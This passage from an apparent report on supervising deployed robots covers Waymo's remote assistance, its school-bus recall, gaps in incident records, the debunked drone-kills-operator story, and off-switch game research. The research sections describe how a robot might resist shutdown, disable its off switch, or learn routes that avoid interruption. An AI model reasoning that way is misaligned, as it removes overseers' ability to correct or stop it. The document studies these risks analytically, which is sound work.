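On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the outage affected the company's driverless taxis, which treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, and the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". The resulting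 backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops there in which a car could not proceed for at least two minutes without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

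A rough calculation shows how averages can hide delays when many cars need help at once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time, according to figures it gave in early 2026. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, 70 people could have done them all in 50 minutes. But if 400 cars had sent requests in the same minute, the last would have waited about two and a half minutes for an assistant, long enough to count as one of the reported stops. The 30 seconds and 400 cars are assumptions, since Waymo has not published how long the checks took or how the requests were spread over time. The same assistants were also serving other cities.

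The power cut overloaded other staff too. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a public hearing that city officials called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, says at least three cars got in the way of emergency services and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. However, the software determined when the cars requested help and what they did while waiting. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, distinguishes a car that simply pauses while it waits from one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state. A car that pauses can block the road when the human is slow to respond.

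Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small. It responded to the backlog by giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent similar backlogs, but it also means people will check fewer crossings.

### What companies told the Senate inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies that develop driverless vehicles. His office published the findings in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report comes from a critic of the industry, not a Senate committee, but the companies' own letters are also public. The table combines the report and the letters. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the assistant, in milliseconds (ms).

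| Company | Where assistants work | Delay | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | About 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | About 9 hours |
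| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | Not given |

All seven companies said that the vehicle normally does the driving and that assistants only advise it. Tesla's assistants can also drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) says that an Aurora truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers it. The companies also said that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. However, School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a Waymo car that drove past a stopped school bus after an assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

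Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. For advice, the time a person takes to answer probably matters more than the signal delay. Waymo put its average response time at "a matter of seconds", which is many times the signal delay. The waits during the power cut were longer.

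None of the companies disclosed how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo called these figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little, because the car resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. It also withheld its ratio of assistants to vehicles, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty and a fleet of 3,000, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant.

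That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often vehicles request help. If a request takes 30 seconds to handle, one assistant can serve 43 vehicles only if each goes at least 21 minutes between requests. Assistants would have plenty of spare time if each vehicle asked once an hour, but at one request every 25 minutes they would be almost fully occupied, and even a small surge would produce long waits. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, and an average would not show how the staff cope in the busiest hour.

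### Why people miss objective drift

The supervisors in most of these examples were looking for a machine that was stuck, confused or about to crash. A robot that competently pursues the wrong goal may show none of these signs. The robot that was told to put a plate on the cabinet, for example, neatly put a bowl there instead. Bainbridge noted a similar problem in industrial plants, where an automatic controller can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. Staff can also hide a robot's mistakes, for instance by moving misdelivered parcels to the right bench without reporting the errors.

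Remote assistance also limits what people see, because the robot's own uncertainty determines when they are called in. Waymo says that its assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles, and Tesla told the inquiry in a letter that its operators connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it. A robot that is confident about the wrong goal would not request help. Suppose a parcel robot makes 1,000 deliveries, requests help with 20 and confidently takes ten others to the wrong bench. A supervisor who answers all 20 requests perfectly will see none of the ten mistakes. Checking 50 deliveries at random would give only about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

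This also distorts the fan-out estimate. Neglect time is supposed to end when performance becomes unacceptable, but a company can easily measure it as the time until the robot requests help. A robot that never requests help then appears to need no supervision, so the company may assign more robots to each person, leaving less time for random checks.

In a large fleet, each supervisor may also see too few mistakes to recognise a pattern. Suppose 1,000 robots each make 100 deliveries a day, and one delivery in 10,000 goes to the wrong bench because the robot followed a lamp. The fleet would make ten such mistakes a day. If 50 people supervised 20 robots each, a supervisor who watched every delivery attentively would see one mistake every five days on average. Each mistake would look isolated, giving the supervisor little reason to suspect the lamp.

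### What pooled records can reveal

A company that combines its robots' records can find patterns that no single supervisor could see. The 1,000 parcel robots would make about 300 lamp-related mistakes in a month. If someone had recorded whether the lamps were on, an analyst could find that nearly all the misdelivered parcels had gone to a lit bench. Sharing a policy makes robots fail together, but it also makes their mistakes alike and so easier to recognise once someone collects them.

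Driverless-car companies already pool some of their remote-assistance data. Motional wrote in its letter to the inquiry that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote-assistance requests in 2022 and now account for about 6%, which it credits to its cars getting better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. May Mobility regularly searches a database of its assistants' work for sessions they could have handled better, and turns these into simulated exercises. An assistant who dealt with a few requests an hour would be unlikely to notice either kind of trend.

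Motional's figures are shares of an undisclosed total, so they do not show how far the number of obstacle requests fell. If 90 of every 100 requests originally involved obstacles and the other ten stayed constant, a fall to 6% would mean that obstacle requests had almost disappeared. The share would also fall to 6% if obstacle requests stayed at 90 and the others rose from ten to 1,410. The first explanation fits the company's account much better, but confirming it would require the total.

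Logs of requests for help also omit mistakes made when the robot's confidence is too high to trigger a request. To find those, a company needs evidence that does not depend on the robot's own assessment, such as customer complaints, scans at the packing bench or random checks by people who know the correct result. Someone also has to review that evidence. Uber's cameras had recorded its operators, and the NTSB concluded that regular review of the footage could have revealed their phone use before the crash.

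Pooled records can spread errors as well as reveal them. Motional says that routes reviewed by its assistants can become training data for the whole fleet. If many assistants make the same mistake, such as approving a shortcut through a bus lane, the next version of the policy may learn to take that shortcut without requesting approval. People would then no longer receive the requests that could have alerted them to the mistake.

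## Records of deployed robots: robotaxis, recalls and investigations

Companies usually don't disclose the mistakes made by their robots or by the people supervising them. Driverless taxis in the United States are a partial exception, because federal agencies can demand a company's records and publish some of them. The published documents describe cars in real traffic, where nobody held the conditions constant, as researchers could in the mazes. They are therefore better evidence of what the cars did than of why they did it.

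### A software release and a stopped bus

In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses, often after slowing or stopping.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces this behaviour to an old feature and a new software release. The feature was designed to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and had not caused the behaviour before. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another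 priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September to 14 November | Police issue 12 citations that Waymo links to this behaviour |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
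| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |

A software recall is a formal report of a defect and its remedy, and it doesn't have to take any car off the road. Waymo had finished updating its cars more than three weeks before it filed the recall report. It estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the affected software. It also reported that the behaviour had caused no collisions.

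Waymo's own monitoring detected the event of 22 September. NHTSA learned of the problem from a news report about an incident in Atlanta on the same date. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened NHTSA's investigation on 17 October, the car came out of a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA knew of only this one incident, but it judged that similar ones had probably happened before because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

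The school district in Austin, Texas, then checked its own video and found many more. Its bus drivers had not reported any Waymo violations, an assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November the district had counted 19 since the start of the school year. It has 519 buses, so few drivers can have seen more than one. The pattern became visible only when the district pooled the recordings, much as it would with the parcel robots and their lamps.

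### Violations after the update

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

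The later violations are harder to explain this way. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that Austin officials showed Waymo a video from 1 December in which a bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed it. Early that month the school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two of its cars there for four hours. The district's transport director told Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total.

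Before its November letter, the district had found about 1.5 violations a week. Five more followed in the next eight weeks, but about three of those weeks were school holidays, so the rate fell only to roughly one per school week. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo declined. It believed its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

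### The remote assistant's answer

NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up students on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

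Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo car. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, followed by the car behind it.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The human assistant's answer was clearly wrong, and the car had been waiting correctly until it received that answer. But Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong "No" was enough to send a car past a loading bus. The car also requested help in good light, with every signal on the bus turned on, which suggests that the software could not reliably recognise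 those signals. Waymo has since tested the lighting patterns of stop arms with the district.

The preliminary account does not describe what the assistant could see. Four drivers had passed the bus before the answer came, and the moving traffic may have made "No" seem plausible.

In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already required Waymo to describe the criteria its software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of any remote assistance in the incidents.

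### The 2026 query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the investigation of October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's opening document, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and states that "a majority" of those it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

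The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The first known event came only eight weeks before the update was completed, while the query came almost a year after. If 20 incidents had occurred in those eight weeks and 30 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed, most would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to about 0.9. The opening document marks the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures. Still, since most incidents came after the update, either it left much of the behaviour in place or something else was causing it.

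Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. Citations undercount violations (the first known event did not lead to one), and schools were closed for much of the summer. But cameras on every Austin bus had been recording about one violation a week. If the cameras were still running and the police were still issuing tickets, several school months without a citation would be good evidence that the cars had improved in Austin, and weaker evidence that they had improved in cities whose buses have no cameras.

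### What caused the violations

Waymo's engineers wanted a car to stay stopped for a school bus and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, and the company's filing describes a conflict between these two goals. It also describes a prediction error, because a bus that is loading children is not trying to go anywhere. A simple calculation can show that neither description is complete on its own.

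Suppose the software compares two penalties. Driving past the bus carries a penalty of 4 points. Staying carries a penalty of 10 points multiplied by p, the estimated probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. The car stays as long as p is below 0.4. If the old predictions put p at 0.1 beside a school bus and the new ones put it at 0.6, the release would start sending cars past buses, although the 4 and the 10 had not changed. Waymo has not published how its software weighs these things, and the real method is surely more complicated. But in any system that trades one aim against another, a bad setting can go unnoticed in this way as long as the system's predictions stay within a certain range.

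Engineers could correct the predictions, which would bring p back down, but the bad setting would remain and could cause trouble again in the next release. They could instead raise the penalty for passing the bus to 1,000, so that the car would stay whatever the predictions were. Waymo's update seems closer to the second fix because, according to the filing, the software no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of staying still for a bus with active signals.

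On this account, the specification was flawed from the start, and a change after deployment exposed the flaw. Tests of the earlier software and millions of miles of safe driving would both have missed it. Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, makes a similar point in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He argues that Waymo's cars had driven most of their 100 million miles on other versions of the software, so those miles are little evidence of how the current version treats school buses.

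He also doubts that Waymo's account covers all the incidents. He writes that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or slow down, and that the cars that did stop generally did not move in a way that would have unblocked the bus. The filing does not rule out other causes. It lists 12 citations linked to the behaviour, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven of those were not among the citations. The update also contained "other enhancements" for school buses, which the filing does not describe. The car that stopped on 12 January did so correctly and then moved because of an assistant's answer, so that incident had nothing to do with blocking priority vehicles.

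Some of the evidence fits a wrongly learned goal. Austin's transport director told Ekbatani that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign. Drivers at an ordinary stop sign stop and then go when the way is clear, but a school bus's stop arm, which carries a similar sign, requires them to wait. A policy trained on thousands of ordinary signs and few school buses might well learn "stop, then go when clear" for both, which would be goal misgeneralisation. Koopman speculates that Waymo had moved to a system trained as a whole, from camera images to driving, and that such systems do well in ordinary traffic but are hard to correct in unusual cases. In its filing, however, Waymo attributes the problem to a feature that people designed.

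Waymo could test the idea in simulation. If the cars have learned the stop-sign rule, they should drive on after a short pause even when no vehicle is waiting behind them or behind the bus, and they should stop less often for a bus that flashes its lights without extending the arm. If the cause is the one in the filing, the violations should depend on whether the software predicts that the car is in something's way. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for recordings of each incident that show the car's planned path next to its predictions for other road users. Those recordings would help greatly to distinguish between the two explanations, but the agency has not published them.

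For the violations in autumn 2025, the documents best support the explanation that a change in prediction exposed a flawed priority. Human error explains part of one incident in January. The causes of the remaining later violations are unknown, and nothing published so far can confirm or rule out a learned goal.

### How human drivers compare

Six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, and five of them had human drivers. The Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before it installed the cameras in 2024. Waymo's 24 violations are a tiny share of these, but it had very few cars in the city.

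Koopman roughly compares Waymo's 24 violations among about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with an estimated 1 per 100 for human drivers. However, a taxi spends far more time on the road than a private car. According to NHTSA's opening document, Waymo's fleet of about 2,000 vehicles drove two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per vehicle. An ordinary American car covers a little over 200 miles a week. If cars encounter stopped buses in proportion to their mileage, the gap shrinks from twelvefold to between two- and threefold. It might shrink further if taxis work mostly on busy city streets where buses are common, or widen if they do much of their driving in the evening. The two counts may also cover different periods.

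The number of violations per stopped school bus encountered would settle whether Waymo outperforms human drivers, as it claims. NHTSA asked Waymo in a letter how many stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered. Waymo presumably has such figures, since it reviewed the rates at which human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Neither it nor the agency has published them, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

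Human drivers and Waymo's cars also differ in how they respond to a penalty. About 98% of the people who received a ticket in Austin in the first half of the school year did not receive another. A $300 ticket for one Waymo car has no effect on the others until engineers change the software they share. A correct change improves the whole fleet at once, but if the change is wrong, as seems to have happened at least once here, every car keeps making the same mistake.

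### Other robotaxi recalls

Waymo recalled its software twice more in the first half of 2026. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed.

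In both the flooding and school-bus cases, the car slows for a hazard and then drives on, but the causes could be quite different. In the flooding case, the software may have failed to recognise how deep the water was, which would be a capability failure, or it may have recognised the depth and given too much weight to making progress. The recall letter does not show which of these happened. The planned update for construction zones is meant to detect when a car is inside one as well as to keep it out, which suggests that detection was at least part of the problem there.

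Waymo also responded differently in these two cases. It had no finished remedy when it filed, so it restricted where and when the cars could drive. It tightened their weather limits and updated their maps after the flooding, and cut back motorway driving because of the construction zones. It had refused to impose a similar restriction for school buses, for which it already had an update that it believed worked. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated loading school buses as outside the conditions its cars could handle until it had shown otherwise. The company would have lost some of its busiest hours, but a restriction takes effect at once and does not depend on a correct diagnosis of the cause.

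The most serious case of a designed behaviour going wrong happened on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, which is normally a sensible way to clear the road. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after such a crash.

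The Cruise car carried out a manoeuvre that its engineers had designed, because its software had misidentified what it had just hit. A wrong goal is not needed to explain what it did. In Waymo's account of the school buses, the software similarly misjudged what other vehicles were about to do, and the mistake triggered a normally reasonable rule when the right action was to do nothing.

### The drone that never attacked its operator

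A more dramatic story often appears alongside these cases. In May 2023, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator. After training that penalised this, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. News outlets around the world reported that the simulation had really been run.

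The simulation never took place. Hamilton told the Society within days that he had misspoken, and that he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied having run any such simulation. The story is coherent as an argument about what a badly chosen reward could encourage, since a reward that counts only destroyed sites gives a drone no reason to obey. But it leaves out how training would lead a drone to attack its operator, so it cannot show that this is likely. An agent that learns from its own attempts would have to attack the operator at least once, in a simulation that included the operator as a possible target, and then score higher because the vetoes had stopped.

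### What incident records leave out

Official records are most complete for crashes. Under a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021, companies must report crashes involving their automated vehicles. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The order does not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and NHTSA's letter to Waymo treats incidents outside the order as a separate category. The document that opened the school-bus investigation lists no reports from the manufacturer and one from the media.

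A robot that competently does the wrong thing will often also go unreported, because it avoids the collisions that trigger a report. According to the company's filing, the Waymo cars were still detecting and avoiding people as they passed the buses. Their avoidance of crashes was therefore one reason the problem was not discovered through the order.

Which school bus violations become known depends heavily on who is recording. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the known violations come from Austin because its buses carry cameras, while the reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders. Los Angeles' school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses. That could mean that the cars behaved better there or that nobody recorded their violations.

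Companies can also leave facts out of the reports they do file. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Investigators could establish what had happened because there was video of the crash. They would have less evidence if a robot kept no recordings or its owner deleted them.

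Privately run registers are meant to fill some of the gaps, but they share the weaknesses of their sources. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* is an entry in a public register of incidents involving commercial robots. It is based on three press reports and gives the date of the incident as 6 November 2026, the day the query opened. Anyone counting entries would therefore count one harmless event, on a day when perhaps no car passed a bus, instead of the many violations that led to the query. Such a register is useful for finding cases but not for estimating how often they occur.

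There are far fewer public records of robots in warehouses and homes. These robots do not use public roads, so the order on crashes does not apply to them, and no bus camera records them from outside. US employers must record serious injuries to their workers, so those records should include a robot arm breaking someone's wrist, but not a robot sending parcels to the wrong bench, however often it happens. In a home, the owner may be the only witness when a robot puts a jar on the wrong shelf, and is likely to move it back and forget about it.

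Injury records can capture far fewer mistakes than robots make. Suppose 10,000 household robots each do 50 tasks a day, and 1 time in 1,000 they competently do the wrong task. They would make 500 mistakes a day, or more than 180,000 a year. If one in 100,000 of these mistakes injured somebody, an injury register would gain about two entries a year, and each would probably look like a freak accident. The manufacturer might be able to see the pattern if the robots sent back their recordings, but it would also need to know what each owner had asked for, and many recordings of successful-looking movements will not show that.

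A record useful for finding objective drift would contain the instruction, the task the robot actually carried out, the software version and how many times robots had met the same situation. A regulator can ask a company for most of these. In the Waymo investigation, the regulator asked only after someone in Atlanta had filmed a car driving around a bus.

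## Stopping, limiting and updating a robot: models, safety engineering and legal duties

People who find a robot doing the wrong thing have to stop it before they can correct it. They usually stop today's robots by pressing a button. Theorists have studied whether a more capable robot would have a reason to prevent people from pressing it.

### The off-switch game

A robot can't finish its task once someone has switched it off, so a robot that plans far enough ahead has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* what would give it a reason to leave the switch alone.

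In their game, the robot aims to benefit a person but is unsure how much its plan is worth to that person. It moves first and has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling the off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the plan and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

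| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 6 − 10e |

Deferring to a faultless person is worth three times as much as acting, because the person allows only good plans. This advantage shrinks as the person's error rate e rises, and disappears at e = 0.4. With these stakes, a robot that assigns a probability p of at least one half to its plan being good gains by deferring only if e is below 1 − p, the probability it assigns to the plan being bad.

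The person's decision must also depend on whether the plan is good. If the person switched the robot off at random half the time, deferring would be worth 1, less than acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve:

gain from deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

Here μ is the plan's expected value and σ² is the variance of the robot's beliefs. S measures how steeply the chance of permission rises with the plan's value, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random.

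It is not always desirable for a robot to defer to its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would only add danger.

Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them. In the model, the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. The game also doesn't count the person's time. If each question took away 1 point, deferring would be worth 5 − 10e, and its advantage would disappear at an error rate of 0.3 instead of 0.4. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when to call on people whose capacity for oversight is limited.

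### When the robot's estimates are wrong

The result depends on the robot being uncertain when it ought to be. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts Carey's objection, from a 2018 paper, that a robot with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality may still refuse correction. Suppose the true probability that the plan is good is 0.6, but the robot puts it at 0.99 and believes that the person errs 5% of the time. By the robot's estimates, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5.

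A robot that has learned the wrong goal could easily be in this position. If following the lamp always led the parcel robot to the right bench in training, its training gave it no evidence that following the lamp isn't what people want.

Garber and colleagues extended the game to cases where the robot and the person have different information. *The Oversight Game* reports their finding that private information can lead even an agent with the right goal to resist shutdown. For example, a parcel robot might have scanned a label that redirects an urgent parcel to another door. The supervisor, who cannot see the label, sees the robot heading the wrong way and reaches for the switch. A robot that got past the supervisor would do some good here, but the supervisor could not distinguish it from one that was following a lamp. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if a robot can learn about its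 plan in other ways, it may gain by disabling the switch, investigating and then deciding for itself.

One approach is to build robots that represent their uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. The paper therefore warns against learning methods that produce a single best estimate. Avoiding those methods does not ensure that the robot is uncertain about the right things.

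Another reply is to train for deference directly, by rewarding robots that accept correction and penalising those that avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* attributes this idea to Christiano and calls it the strongest available reply to its own pessimistic argument. This training works only if the deference carries over to new situations. A robot whose trainers always wore orange vests might learn to stop for orange vests, which would be another case of goal misgeneralisation.

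*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving a robot several separate utilities in a strict order of priority. This design does not need the robot to be uncertain about people's preferences. If keeping the off switch working ranks above the task, no number of delivered parcels can outweigh disabling the switch. The proof covers an agent that already has these utilities. Developers of a learned robot would still have to train a network to have them, and would face all the difficulties of specification and learning described earlier.

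These models describe an agent that weighs the consequences of its options. None of the earlier experiments showed a VLA doing this or protecting its off switch. The game is more relevant to robots controlled by a general-purpose language model, since such a model can reason about being stopped.

Reinforcement learning could produce a similar effect without any reasoning. If a supervisor often stops a parcel robot near the front desk, the robot earns less reward on that route, and training may teach it to take a longer one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that, under certain limits on how often people interrupt, some learning methods avoid this problem and learn the same best policy as they would without interruptions.

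### Stopping without causing harm

An emergency stop on a factory robot cuts power to the motors through a circuit separate from the learned policy, so it works whatever the policy has learned. It can cut the power immediately or bring the machine to a controlled halt first. A controlled halt is gentler, but it takes longer and needs some part of the control system to keep working.

For some robots, simply cutting the power is dangerous. Engineers therefore plan for a minimal-risk state, which is the safest condition the robot can reach and stay in when it cannot or should not continue its task. The right state depends on the robot and its surroundings:

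| Robot | Risk if it simply stops or loses power | Lower-risk state |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm holding a load | Drops the load or sags | Brakes on, gripper closed |
| Walking humanoid | Falls, perhaps onto someone | Sitting, then power off |
| Driverless car | Blocks traffic or an ambulance | Parked out of the way |
| Household robot at a stove | Leaves a pan on the heat | Heat off, arm clear |

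The stove is an example of a wider problem. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that in many household tasks the instruction is harmless but a hazard develops during the task, so the robot has to remove the hazard, not just stop.

Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a two-legged warehouse robot, is meant to stop or sit down to avoid hitting a person. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, and legged humanoids are less predictable near people than wheeled robots.

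Reaching a minimal-risk state usually requires the robot to move, and the movement depends on the robot judging its situation correctly. The Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian because it misjudged the crash and pulled over, as cars normally do to reach such a state.

A robot also needs a way to stop that does not rely on the suspect policy. If a humanoid takes three seconds to sit down and its main policy controls the movement, then for those three seconds people depend on the policy they are trying to stop.

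### Controllers that don't depend on the policy

Learned policies often need outside limits even when they complete their tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, a set of tests that checks simulated robots against safety rules at every moment. Policies that completed more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one rule.

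An independent safety controller sits between the policy and the motors. It can cap the robot's speed or force, or keep it a set distance from people, whatever movement the policy outputs.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre a second. The controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to brake. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 64 cm. The arm covers 10 cm before it starts braking and about 15 cm while braking. To avoid contact, the controller must therefore begin to stop the arm when the gap is 89 cm, plus an allowance for sensor error. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres a second and brakes in 0.1 seconds, about 36 cm is enough.

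A fixed distance would make a robot useless on a crowded table, where it has to work a few centimetres from other objects. A more flexible method is the control barrier function, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as fast to compute and minimally invasive. Engineers define a number h that is positive in free space and zero at the surface of an obstacle, and require that

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h.

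If h is the distance to an obstacle and α is 2 per second, a robot hand 50 cm away may approach at up to 100 cm a second. At 10 cm the limit is 20 cm a second, and at 1 cm it is 2. The permitted speed shrinks in proportion to the distance, so the hand never reaches the obstacle. At each moment, a program chooses the permitted movement closest to the policy's command.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built such a filter to cover a whole robot arm and any object it is holding. Depth cameras map the occupied space, and the program computes h from the map as the scene changes. In simulated tasks with obstacles, π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of attempts without the filter and 91.2% with it, and it also completed more tasks with the filter. The researchers then ran the filter on a physical arm while obstacles moved and people interfered.

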